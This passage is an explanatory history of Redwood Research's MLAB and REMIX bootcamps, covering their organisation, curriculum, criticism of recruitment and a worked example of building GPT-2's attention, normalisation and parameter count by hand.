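# MLAB and REMIX, Redwood Research's bootcamps in machine learning and interpretability

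## Redwood Research in 2021 and the ideas behind the bootcamps

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was a three-week course in Berkeley, California, where people interested in the safety of artificial intelligence built modern neural networks from scratch. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had started this line of work in mid-2021, ran it twice in 2022. The following winter, Redwood ran the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), in which a larger group spent about a month trying to explain how small language models produce their output. Redwood's concern was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people checking them.

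### A new organisation and its office

In a conversation published by Redwood Research in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris recalled that he and several colleagues dropped an earlier project in mid-2021 and turned to empirical alignment research, meaning experiments on real models. By October they had a staff of ten. *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) listed Nate Thomas as chief executive, Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer. Thomas has degrees in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Redwood's *Nate Thomas* profile credits him as a co-founder. Shlegeris came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older Berkeley group, according to Redwood's *Buck Shlegeris* profile.

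Thomas also sat on the board, with Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a small group that worked on alignment theory, and had suggested the idea for Redwood's first project. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that supplied most of Redwood's money. Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants totalling $9,420,000, a large sum for a new organisation with ten people and its first paper still months away. When it later recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, Open Philanthropy said its earlier support was from 2021.

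Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on "longtermist" projects, which aim to improve the distant future, often by lowering the risk of a catastrophe. Jack R and billzito said Redwood had created it to help people share knowledge. Staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center often worked there, so visitors on a three-week course would meet many people in the field. Thomas later stopped leading Redwood and became chief executive of Constellation.

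### The machine-learning vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear operation and repeats this through many layers. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and Redwood later studied closely, has about 124 million weights. A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

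A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Redwood's first project accidentally provided a good example of what training does. Redwood took an existing language model and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on fan fiction. Someone had chosen the stories by taking the first files in alphabetical order, and nearly all of them were about Alex Rider, the teenage spy in a series of novels. According to Shlegeris, when the model was then given a sentence to complete in which a man asks the narrator's name, it filled in "Alex" about 70 per cent of the time.

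Loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln(p)

If the next token is "Alex" and the model gave it a probability of 0.7, the loss on that token is about 0.36. If the narrator's name is instead "Maria" and the model gave that only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Averaging the loss over many tokens gives a single score for the model. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text, works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect it, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough steps on Alex Rider stories, the model predicts "Alex" as the likely name.

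A transformer is the neural network design behind GPT-2, BERT (a Google model from 2018) and most later language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In these layers, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and other parts process each position separately.

Training a model produces weights that work but doesn't explain why they work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations inside it. Redwood Research pointed out to prospective researchers that experiments in this field are unusually easy to control, because software can read or change the numbers inside a network at will. The difficulty is that researchers know relatively little about what kinds of structure to expect. Redwood took up this work in late 2021, after Anthropic, an AI company founded that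 year by former OpenAI staff, shared some of its unpublished results.

### Why an alignment group wanted engineers

Redwood's first project used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on those failures. From August 2021, the team applied it to a classifier that was supposed to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wrote up the results.

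Redwood called this kind of work applied alignment research. Theorists such as Christiano proposed schemes for keeping very capable systems safe, and Redwood would build simple versions with the models then available to find out what went wrong. Its leaders reasoned, roughly, that an AI company will use a safety technique if the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. Redwood hoped to reduce the inconvenience by sorting out the practical problems before a company had to face them, and had no plans to add to the pressure.

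Most of those practical problems are engineering problems. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) ended with a call for staff and a list of sample tasks. One was to add gradient clipping, a cap on the size of a single training step, then run the training under many different settings and analyse the results. Others were to spread training over several processors so that the team could use bigger models, build a web page where contractors could compare two story continuations, and build a dashboard for tracking experiments. Shlegeris also described the project as a long run of statistics problems, each a bit too hard to solve in twenty minutes at eight in the evening.

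Hardly anything on that list is specific to alignment. In *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, Buck (the name under which Shlegeris posts) and Nadeau (2022) argued that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so a student might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge to alignment later. They made a partial exception for interpretability, which they thought was a good way to learn how the systems work as well as a research topic.

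Redwood was competing with Anthropic for some of the same recruits. On 29 November 2021, the day Redwood's hiring notice went up, Jones (2021), in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, told a mailing list for women in machine learning that Anthropic wanted people who could contribute code to the major machine-learning libraries, because all of its research depended on that. The pool was small enough to make a course for 20 people a sizeable intervention. That autumn, Redwood guessed very roughly that about 100 people worldwide did alignment research out of concern about existential risk, and that perhaps 30 to 100 more would start if the right institutions existed.

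Engineering skill may not have been the main thing missing. When Redwood's staff listed their likely bottlenecks in October 2021, they named people who could lead machine-learning projects and judge which problems to work on, as well as people who could carry the projects out. They also worried that theory was too immature to supply enough projects worth doing. A short course in building neural networks helps people carry out projects, but it does much less to improve their judgement and doesn't increase the supply of good projects.

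In the 2026 conversation, Shlegeris said the bootcamps were meant about equally for people who would do safety research at Redwood, people who would do it elsewhere, and people whose other useful work would benefit from knowing some machine learning. He attributed roughly 70 per cent of the motivation to helping people already interested in AI safety get jobs in it and do them well, and a smaller part to winning over newcomers.

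### The App Academy model

Shlegeris's own experience strongly influenced the choice of a bootcamp. At 19 he had moved to the United States to attend App Academy, a full-time web programming school that Kush Patel and Ned Ruggeri had founded in 2012. Ruggeri, a former Google engineer, wrote the original curriculum and taught several hundred students, according to his profile on the programmers' forum Hacker News. In 2021 he and Shlegeris designed the curriculum for the first MLAB.

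Patel described the school in *Interview with Kush Patel, founder of App Academy* (Eggleston, 2014). The course took 12 weeks. It admitted roughly 5 per cent of applicants, including complete beginners, and gave everyone 50 to 100 hours of preparatory exercises so that each student could write a non-trivial program by the first day. Between 30 and 40 per cent of students lived on the premises. The teaching assistants came from the top few per cent of earlier students, because the school had found it hard to hire from outside. Patel's view of teaching came from his own experience of trying to learn programming the way he had learned mathematics, with 90 per cent of his time spent reading and 10 per cent doing. He concluded that the proportions should be reversed.

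Students spent much of the day pair programming, which App Academy describes as two students sharing a computer, keyboard and text editor to write the same piece of code. A graduate of a later, 16-week version told Course Report that students had about eight hours of lectures and programming a day, plus a few hours of reading and homework at night.

Students paid tuition only once they had found a job. Patel told Communications of the ACM that he thought this policy was why some 500 people applied each term for 20 places. The policy also gave the school a direct financial interest in whether its graduates could do the work.

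Shlegeris remembered the course for its atmosphere. He lived with other students on the floor of the office and programmed for most of the day, whereas at university, he thought, social pressure favours messing about. He also thought that beginners at programming lose a lot of time to small, annoying obstacles, and that they can keep going for hours if somebody nearby can clear an obstacle in a few minutes. He had enjoyed the course even though he was more experienced than his classmates, which may be part of why he later expected MLAB to be useful to people who already knew some machine learning.

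MLAB kept much of App Academy's format, including the preparatory work, pair programming, teaching assistants and full days in one building. Buck and Nadeau told applicants to expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, on top of lectures and readings. But MLAB lasted a quarter as long as App Academy. It took people who could already program well, so it could skip the basics and start with neural networks.

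MLAB also differed from App Academy in who paid. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) offered free travel, housing and food, and sought "technically talented effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. (Oliver Habryka was at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and ran the first bootcamp jointly with Redwood.) Many of Shlegeris's classmates at App Academy had been under more financial pressure. He recalled a wedding photographer from Minnesota who earned too little and saw the course as his one shot at a better career, and he thought the energy in the room came from people like that. MLAB could copy App Academy's timetable and its practice of working in pairs, but it had no equivalent of that pressure and relied on choosing people who already cared about the subject.

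### Timeline

Accounts from later years do not always agree on dates and numbers. In the 2026 conversation, Shlegeris placed the first MLAB in December 2021, with 40 participants "or something". The announcement by Habryka and Buck gives 3 to 22 January 2022, and Buck and Nadeau, writing less than four months after it ended, counted 28 participants. They planned about 40 places for the second bootcamp, which may be where Shlegeris's figure comes from. They warned that the second bootcamp might move by a week either way, and Redwood Research's page on MLAB confirms only the month, August 2022. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) announced REMIX for "this winter", with most of the researchers due in December or January.

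| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Shlegeris and colleagues turn to empirical alignment research |
| August 2021 | Redwood begins its adversarial training project |
| 3 November 2021 | Redwood and Lightcone announce the first MLAB |
| 3–22 January 2022 | First MLAB, at Constellation |
| 6 May 2022 | Redwood announces the second MLAB |
| 15 August–2 September 2022 | Second MLAB, at Constellation (planned dates) |
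| 27 October 2022 | Redwood announces REMIX |
| Winter 2022–23 | REMIX, in Berkeley |

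## The two MLAB bootcamps of 2022

### The January run

Habryka and Buck closed applications for the first MLAB on 15 November 2021, twelve days after announcing it. They aimed to answer everyone by 22 November, which left successful applicants six weeks to arrange a trip to Berkeley. They expected to invite about 20 people, and 28 took part. They had hoped for a mixture of students, young professionals, and people with a track record in alignment or effective altruism who wanted to brush up their machine learning. But Buck and Nadeau reported that about two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't take a job straight away.

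The organisers paid for travel, housing and food, and lent each participant a desktop computer with the machine-learning software already set up (doing this can easily take a beginner a day). They also let people leave early if they had to, because university terms and jobs start at different points in January.

Participants pair programmed for about eight hours a day, five days a week, with an optional sixth day. Over three weeks, that was about 120 hours, or 144 with every optional day, not counting the daily lectures and readings. Participants later reported that the course was very time-consuming, and Buck and Nadeau strongly advised the next group not to have other commitments during it. They didn't expect everyone to finish each day's exercises, and they preferred people to understand part of the material deeply than to rush through all of it.

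### What the participants built

Participants prepared by practising array programming in PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. PyTorch can perform an operation on a whole array of numbers at once, which is much faster than processing them one by one. The first week opened with an exercise that used the same skill to write a renderer, a program that draws a picture of a three-dimensional scene. A simple renderer may have to compare every pixel with every object. With 10,000 pixels and 500 triangles, that makes five million comparisons, which PyTorch can do together if the programmer lines up the arrays correctly.

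The participants then wrote all the layers of ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015, and loaded in the weights of a trained copy. They tried out some interpretability techniques on the result. After that they wrote their own versions of several training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

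The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. A person has to choose the learning rate. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, each step overshoots. The participants used remote machines to train a simple network repeatedly under different settings and see which worked best.

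They finished the week by building a small clone of part of PyTorch, concentrating on backpropagation, the method that finds all the gradients. Suppose a small increase in a weight raises some intermediate number three times as much, and an increase in the intermediate number raises the loss twice as much. The gradient for the weight is then 2 × 3 = 6. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, multiplying these effects, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. Changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the model would instead take about 124 million runs for GPT-2 small. An optional day covered CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, and participants could see how close their code came to PyTorch's speed.

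Participants spent the second week on transformers. They built BERT from scratch and loaded Google's trained weights into it, then built GPT-2 and added beam search, which generates text by keeping several possible continuations open at once. Suppose a model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, but the most likely continuation after "A" has a probability of only 0.3, while the most likely one after "B" has 0.9. Always choosing the most likely next token gives a sequence with probability 0.18, while a beam search that keeps both options open for one more step finds the sequence with probability 0.36. Participants also fine-tuned BERT to classify texts, fine-tuned GPT-2 on a particular body of writing, and tried some interpretability techniques on GPT-2.

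At the end of that week and the start of the next, the course covered training on several processors. In data-parallel training, each processor holds a complete copy of the model, works on its own share of the text and averages its gradients with the others'. This fails when the model is too big for one processor. Pipeline parallelism solves this by putting different layers on different processors, and tensor parallelism by dividing the arithmetic within a single layer. Redwood had listed this kind of work among its sample tasks for new staff.

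Most of the third week's other exercises covered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. Participants implemented a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward from each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They also implemented policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards. They then applied reinforcement learning to language models, where the action is choosing the next token and the reward can be a score for the finished text. The week also included more work on interpreting transformers and an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when training may have rewarded it for saying something else. An optional fourth week was for final projects and Q&A sessions with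 alignment researchers.

This differed somewhat from the plan. In November, Habryka and Buck had tentatively planned a third week on training transformers, in which participants would set up a system for running experiments and analyse the results. They had warned that the curriculum was still changing, and their list didn't mention reinforcement learning or interpretability. By January, all three weeks included interpretability, probably because Redwood had begun its own work on the subject that autumn.

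### How little of it was about alignment

When the organisers asked participants at the end what had surprised them, a common answer was how little the main curriculum covered alignment. Apart from interpretability, the optional ELK day was the only part of the three-week timetable that dealt with a problem specific to alignment.

Shlegeris had left alignment out on purpose because he saw the skills involved as general machine learning skills. He had a good case for the work Redwood was hiring people to do. Someone trying to find out why a training run keeps failing needs to know how training works, and hours of discussion about the risks of advanced AI won't help much. Another argument, which Shlegeris didn't make in the post with Nadeau, is that people can read about alignment at home but can't easily get three weeks of pair programming with a teaching assistant in the room.

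His argument is weaker when it comes to choosing what to work on. A person can build GPT-2 from scratch without knowing which experiments would reveal anything about a dangerous model. Redwood's staff had worried the previous autumn about a shortage of people who could judge that. The training was also just as useful to anyone who wanted to make AI systems more powerful, so the exercises themselves did not push participants towards safety work.

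Participants did hear about alignment outside the exercises. Buck and Nadeau mentioned various question sessions with researchers and "quite a lot of casual discussion", and participants joined communal lunches in an office where many alignment researchers worked. This is a reasonable way to pick up a field's opinions, but an uneven one, because what people hear depends on who they sit with. Anyone who had to return to university after the third week would also have missed the fourth week's sessions.

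### The August run

Redwood organised the second MLAB without Lightcone and expected space for about 40 participants. It hasn't published how many people came, even on its MLAB page, which does give the month. The closest available figure is Shlegeris's recollection of roughly 40 people, but he gave that number for the first MLAB.

Redwood again offered to pay for travel, housing and food, and it promised to help people from other countries get visas, but visas evidently remained a problem. In *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection*, an organiser from the effective altruism group at Aalto University in Finland recalled that they had wanted to attend MLAB but couldn't for visa reasons. The group instead ran its own bootcamp from 16 to 26 August, during the weeks Redwood had scheduled for the second MLAB.

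Buck and Nadeau expected to teach transformer interpretability more systematically the second time. Redwood's staff had spent much of the time since January researching the subject and, as the post put it, "have a bunch more opinions now". They thought they might also add more of the relevant mathematics, and hoped to get through the material more efficiently now that they had taught it once. They didn't plan to add more lessons on alignment. They had heard that participants were surprised by how few there were, so they explained the policy to the next group of applicants.

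A larger course needed more teachers. Redwood offered teaching assistants a competitive salary and required them either to know the material already or to have the month before the course free to study all of it. One reader asked whether a month would be enough for someone with little experience of machine learning, and was told that it was possible but unlikely, and that such a person would be better off as a participant. For people who already knew the material, Buck and Nadeau presented the job as a way to strengthen their understanding and get to know Redwood and the wider alignment community in the Bay Area.

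### Getting in

Applicants for the second run had three weeks, until 27 May 2022, to fill in a form. They then took online tests and talked to a member of staff. The first run had many more applicants than places, though Redwood didn't say how many. Buck and Nadeau encouraged people who hadn't got a place to apply again.

Redwood wanted strong programmers who were comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. It expected applicants to know basic vector calculus and what eigenvectors are (the directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning). They didn't need to know about Jacobian matrices, which record how each output of a calculation changes with each input, but they would need to learn them quickly because backpropagation relies on them. The same went for tensor diagrams, a notation that draws each array as a shape with one line for every dimension.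 Joining lines from two shapes means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

The programming and mathematics requirements kept out most people, but participants needed little experience of machine learning as long as they did the preparatory exercises. Shlegeris guessed that the course would also be useful to people who knew the field fairly well, and said that he had learned some details himself while preparing it. The only people he advised to stay away were those who saw nothing new on the timetable that they wanted to learn. Redwood expected the second group to be about half students and half professionals, which would have been a clear change from January.

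Redwood also selected for motive. Anyone could apply, but Buck and Nadeau warned that the process would "strongly favour" people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism. This criterion was a little broader than the first announcement, in which the organisers expected to invite effective altruists, because it also covered programmers who cared about alignment but had no interest in the movement. Applicants didn't have to commit to technical research, and Redwood was happy to take people who might end up doing theory or movement building.

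The two announcements don't explain why Redwood preferred such people, but it's easy to see why it would. Redwood was giving away an expensive course to a small number of people, and it wanted more alignment research in return. The course taught almost nothing that would lead a graduate to work on alignment in particular, and the skills it did teach were in demand across the technology industry. So what participants did with those skills depended heavily on what they had wanted to do before they came. A course with more alignment in it could perhaps have taken more undecided people and tried to persuade them.

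### The complaint about gatekeeping

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. They complained that Redwood hired almost exclusively from the effective altruism movement and had few senior machine-learning researchers. They argued that Redwood was also a gatekeeper because it ran Constellation and MLAB, so its choices affected the whole field as well as its own staff. They did not object to the teaching, and cited MLAB's good reviews as a sign that Redwood could recruit well. They wanted it to use that ability to attract more experienced engineers from outside its usual circles.

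Some readers objected to the anonymity. *against anonymous hit pieces*, a response on the same forum, accepted that anonymous criticism can help whistleblowers but argued that people generally have a right to face their accusers and that anonymous accusations are open to abuse. That is a fair worry about the critics' claims concerning Redwood's working culture, which rested on private conversations that outsiders can't check. It matters much less for the claim about recruitment, since Redwood had stated its preference in both MLAB announcements.

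Whether Redwood was a gatekeeper depends on what the people it turned down could do instead. They could learn machine learning elsewhere, but they couldn't get MLAB's exercises, at least at first. Several people asked for the material in the comments on the second announcement, and one of them later added a note that it was not public. Redwood has since let people request access to the curriculum, which answers much of this objection. Three weeks at Constellation, eating lunch with people who worked at Redwood, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy, were harder to replace. Knowing some of them was a considerable advantage in such a small field, and the critics seem to be right on this point.

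The preference also had a disadvantage for Redwood. Selecting from one movement is a quick way to find people who care about a problem, but they tend to have heard the same arguments and read the same things. If everyone already agrees about which research is promising, they are more likely to miss a mistake in that judgment. An experienced machine-learning engineer from outside the movement might have been less convinced by Redwood's plans and more useful for that reason. It is hard to know how many such engineers would have come to a three-week bootcamp for beginners, however welcoming the announcement.

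Nate Thomas replied to the critics on behalf of Redwood Research. He shared many of their concerns and thought Redwood's most important mistake was growing too fast, but he didn't respond to the complaint about recruiting from one movement.

### What participants thought of it

The participants who commented on the course liked it. The best-known endorsement came from Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Replying to the critics, she called MLAB "the best teaching/learning experience I've had by a fairly wide margin", but added that she was socially very close to Redwood and so not really impartial. Another person who had taken the summer course agreed that the quality was impressive, but said they had got only a moderate amount out of it and would have got much more a year or two earlier. They also suspected that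 running bootcamps might distract Redwood from its main work.

That second comment seems to conflict with one result of the January survey. Several participants had worried that they knew too much or too little machine learning for the course, and were pleasantly surprised to find it valuable anyway. The two accounts can both be true, since an experienced person may well enjoy and learn from three weeks of exercises while a beginner learns much more in the same time. Other participants said the course was more useful than they expected, and many were surprised by how much they liked building things themselves.

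Nadeau and colleagues asked participants in the second run "How likely are you to recommend future MLAB programs to a friend/colleague?" and got an average of 9.2 out of 10. This is a very good score, but an average can hide some dissatisfaction. If 40 people had answered, for example, 32 could have given a 10 and eight a 6. Redwood didn't publish the spread of the answers or how many people answered, and it reported both surveys in posts meant to attract applicants for its next programme.

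The larger problem is that neither survey measured learning. People who have enjoyed three free weeks in California with interesting company are likely to recommend the experience even if they didn't learn much. Redwood could have tested participants at the start and the end, say by asking them to find the errors in a broken transformer, but it reported no such test. Even that wouldn't have shown how much they would have learned on their own in the same three weeks. They were strong programmers who were willing to spend their holidays learning machine learning, and many would presumably have made progress anyway.

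Redwood had turned away many applicants for the first run, so it could have followed up those who narrowly missed a place and compared them with those who narrowly got in. Both groups would have been small, but the comparison would have been better evidence of the course's effect than any average rating.

Redwood didn't run a third MLAB, despite the good reviews. When a reader asked about one in October 2022, Nadeau replied that there were no concrete plans either way. By then Redwood was recruiting for REMIX, which would open with a week of new exercises taught in MLAB's style, with pair programming and a prepared curriculum. Redwood later confirmed on its MLAB page that it had no plans for another run.

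## Building a transformer from scratch as a way to learn

The central exercise at MLAB was to rebuild two published language models, BERT and GPT-2, from their basic parts. A copy of the material later appeared on GitHub, where mtrazzi (2023) posted solutions with a link to the exercises. The BERT solution is under the first day of the second week, and the GPT-2 solution is under the third day.

A transformer doesn't take much code. *Transformer Architecture* contains a complete GPT-2 in about 100 lines of NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic on arrays. The code is hard to get right because a mistake in almost any line can spoil the output without stopping the program.

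### From tokens to lists of numbers

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a list of 768 numbers, an embedding, for each one. It also stores a list of 768 numbers for each of the 1,024 positions a text can fill. For each token in a text, the program looks up the token's list and its position's list and adds them number by number. The position lists help the model distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which contain the same tokens in a different order.

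This made-up example uses two numbers per token to keep the arithmetic simple. In the text "The old dog", the embedding of "dog" is (0.9, 1.2) and the list for the third position is (0.1, −0.2), so their sum is (1, 1). The same step gives (1, 0) for "The" and (0, 1) for "old".

### One attention head by hand

An attention head multiplies each token's list of numbers by three matrices of weights to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It then compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies.

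Suppose the matrices turn a list (a, b) into the query (a, b), the key (−a, 2b) and the value (b, a). The query for "dog" is then (1, 1). To score "old", whose key is (0, 2), the head multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. It divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a query, here √2. (GPT-2's queries have 64 entries, so it divides by 8.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

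weight = exp(score ÷ √2) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ √2) over all visible tokens

| Token | Input | Key | Value | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| old | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| dog | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up:

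0.07 × (0, 1) + 0.62 × (1, 0) + 0.31 × (1, 1) = (0.93, 0.38)

Most of this result comes from "old", so the position of "dog" now holds some information about the adjective before it. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, each producing 64 numbers. The program joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a fourth matrix, which mixes the heads' results, a step the small example leaves out.

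Anthropic's researchers published harder exercises of this kind on Transformer Circuits. The reader has to write down the individual weights that would make an attention head carry out a given algorithm. The researchers had found this a useful way to make sure they understood the whole mechanism.

The learner must also keep GPT-2 from using later tokens, because its training task is to predict them. This step, called masking, sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before softmax, which makes its weight zero. At "old", the head above then puts a weight of 0.20 on "The" and 0.80 on "old" itself. Without masking, about 45 per cent of the weight at "old" goes to "dog", the word the model is supposed to predict there. *The Illustrated GPT-2 (Visualizing Transformer Language Models)* has helpful diagrams of attention with and without masking.

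BERT lets every position use the whole text. Lecture slides from MIT list its two training tasks as filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another, which is called next-sentence prediction. To fill in a hidden word, the model can use the words on both sides of it.

### The rest of the model

Each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, which works on every position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple function to each and shrinks the result back to 768. The function, GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. Suppose the layer receives (1, −1) for "dog" and calculates the first number minus the second as one of its intermediate results. That gives 2, which GELU turns into 1.95. If the layer received (−1, 1) instead, the same calculation would give −2,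 which GELU would turn into −0.05. Without GELU, the expansion and the shrinking would amount to one matrix multiplication, and the extra 2,304 numbers would add nothing.

The two layers together make a block, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them. A layer doesn't replace the list it works on. It calculates a change and adds it to the list. After the attention head above, the list for "dog" goes from (1, 1) to (1, 1) + (0.93, 0.38) = (1.93, 1.38). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. By the end of the model it contains the original embedding plus 24 additions, two from each block. Modular's *Transformer block* writes the rule as a line of code:

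x = x + sublayer(layer_norm(x))

Here "sublayer" means either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer. The addition also helps training by giving gradients a direct path back through all 12 blocks.

The other function in that line, layer normalisation, keeps the numbers in a steady range. It subtracts the list's average from each number and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. The list (0, 6, 6, 8) has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so it becomes (−1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1). The list (0, 60, 60, 80) gives the same result. The model then multiplies each number by a trained scale and adds a trained shift. With only two numbers in a list, the larger always becomes 1 and the smaller −1, so (1.93, 1.38) turns into the (1, −1) that the feed-forward layer received. GPT-2 normalises before each layer, whereas BERT normalises after the addition,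 so participants who had just built BERT couldn't reuse their code unchanged.

To predict the next token, GPT-2 normalises the final list once more and compares it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the final list for "dog" is (1, −1) and the vocabulary has three words with these embeddings: "barked" (1, −1), "slept" (1, 0) and "blue" (1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the next word is "barked", the loss is −ln(0.67), or about 0.4.

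### Checking the copy against the original

Google and OpenAI published the trained weights, so a learner can load them into a home-made model and compare its outputs with those of the original. The learner first has to name each part of the model as the weights file does, or write code that translates between the two sets of names. Given the same text, both models should then produce the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the scores differ by more than that, the learner can compare the residual streams after each block to find where they first diverge.

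A useful habit is to write down the dimensions of every array, as LP does for the whole model in *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*. Three tokens make a 3 × 768 array. Splitting it among the 12 heads gives 12 × 3 × 64, and the attention scores are 12 × 3 × 3. Many mistakes produce the wrong dimensions, and the program then stops with an error message.

Some mistakes don't raise an error. OpenAI's weights file stores its matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to PyTorch's standard layer. A 768 × 2,304 matrix won't fit the wrong way round, but the matrix that mixes the heads is 768 × 768 and loads either way. Learners can also get the standard deviation wrong, because PyTorch's usual function divides by one less than the number of entries, whereas layer normalisation divides by the full number. For (0, 6, 6, 8), PyTorch's function gives 3.46 instead of 3. With 768 entries,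 the error is less than a tenth of one per cent, so the model would still write normal English and the learner would probably notice the mistake only by comparing the numbers.

Counting the weights is a quicker check. With the dimensions above, the total for GPT-2 small works out as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
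| 12 blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Each block has 2,362,368 weights in its attention layer, 4,722,432 in its feed-forward layer and 3,072 in its two normalisations. The feed-forward layers have about twice as many weights as the attention layers, although explanations of transformers tend to focus on attention. The total exactly matches the one given by *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator.

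A wrong parameter count can help identify the mistake. A learner who gets 124,438,272 has probably left out the final normalisation. One who gets 163,037,184 has probably given the output step its own embedding table, whereas GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output. Getting the correct count doesn't prove that the model works, because it can have all the right weights and still use them in the wrong order.

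Most of MLAB's other exercises had similar checks. The renderer produced a picture, and ResNet, like BERT, had published weights. Participants who wrote their own backpropagation could compare the gradients with PyTorch's, or change a weight slightly and measure the effect on the loss. If the loss is the square of a weight and the weight is 3, the gradient should be 6. Raising the weight to 3.001 raises the loss from 9 to 9.006001, a rate of 6.001, which is close enough. Parallel training should give nearly the same result as training on one processor. Reinforcement learning is harder to check, because a correct program can fail to learn through bad luck or bad settings, and a faulty one can still improve a little.

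### Small exercises, whole papers and real research

Shlegeris designed the curriculum around small exercises because he thought people learn much faster when they find out quickly whether they are right. He and Nadeau contrasted this with reading papers and trying to replicate a whole paper at once, two common ways of entering the field. Shlegeris admitted that his preference probably also reflected some slightly unusual beliefs about how to do machine-learning research, though many of the researchers he had spoken to mostly agreed with him.

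He was probably right about speed. Someone can find a description of attention clear and still not know that the scores need dividing by 8. Writing the code and comparing it with GPT-2 exposes that gap within minutes. *Building a transformer from scratch*, a guide for people considering careers in alignment, allows 5 to 10 hours to build, train and test a small BERT and another 5 to 10 for a small GPT. Replicating a paper can take far longer. In Adam Mickiewicz University's *Group Research Project*, teams of three to five students get about 40 days to reproduce a paper's main experiment on a laptop, and the course has already vetted the papers on offer as reproducible.

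But replicating a paper teaches things that a prepared exercise can't. Published papers often leave out details, so students have to work out what the researchers did and whether it mattered. Students at Calvin University can satisfy their replication assignment by analysing the decisions that they and the original researchers made. If the results don't match, students also have to consider that the paper may be wrong. MLAB's participants didn't have to consider this with BERT, because any difference from the original was their own mistake.

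Mentored research goes further because it includes choosing the question. An experienced researcher can tell a student after ten minutes that an experiment won't show anything interesting, which the student couldn't learn from testing code.

The main argument for starting with exercises is that a student who doesn't know how a transformer works will have trouble replicating a paper about one, and mentors have too little time to explain matrix dimensions. MLAB's optional week of final projects fits this approach, though one week is short for a research project.

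### Writing the code and learning from it

Redwood never tested its method against another. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on a closely related question, whether people learn less when an AI system helps to write the code. The 52 participants had more than a year's experience of Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

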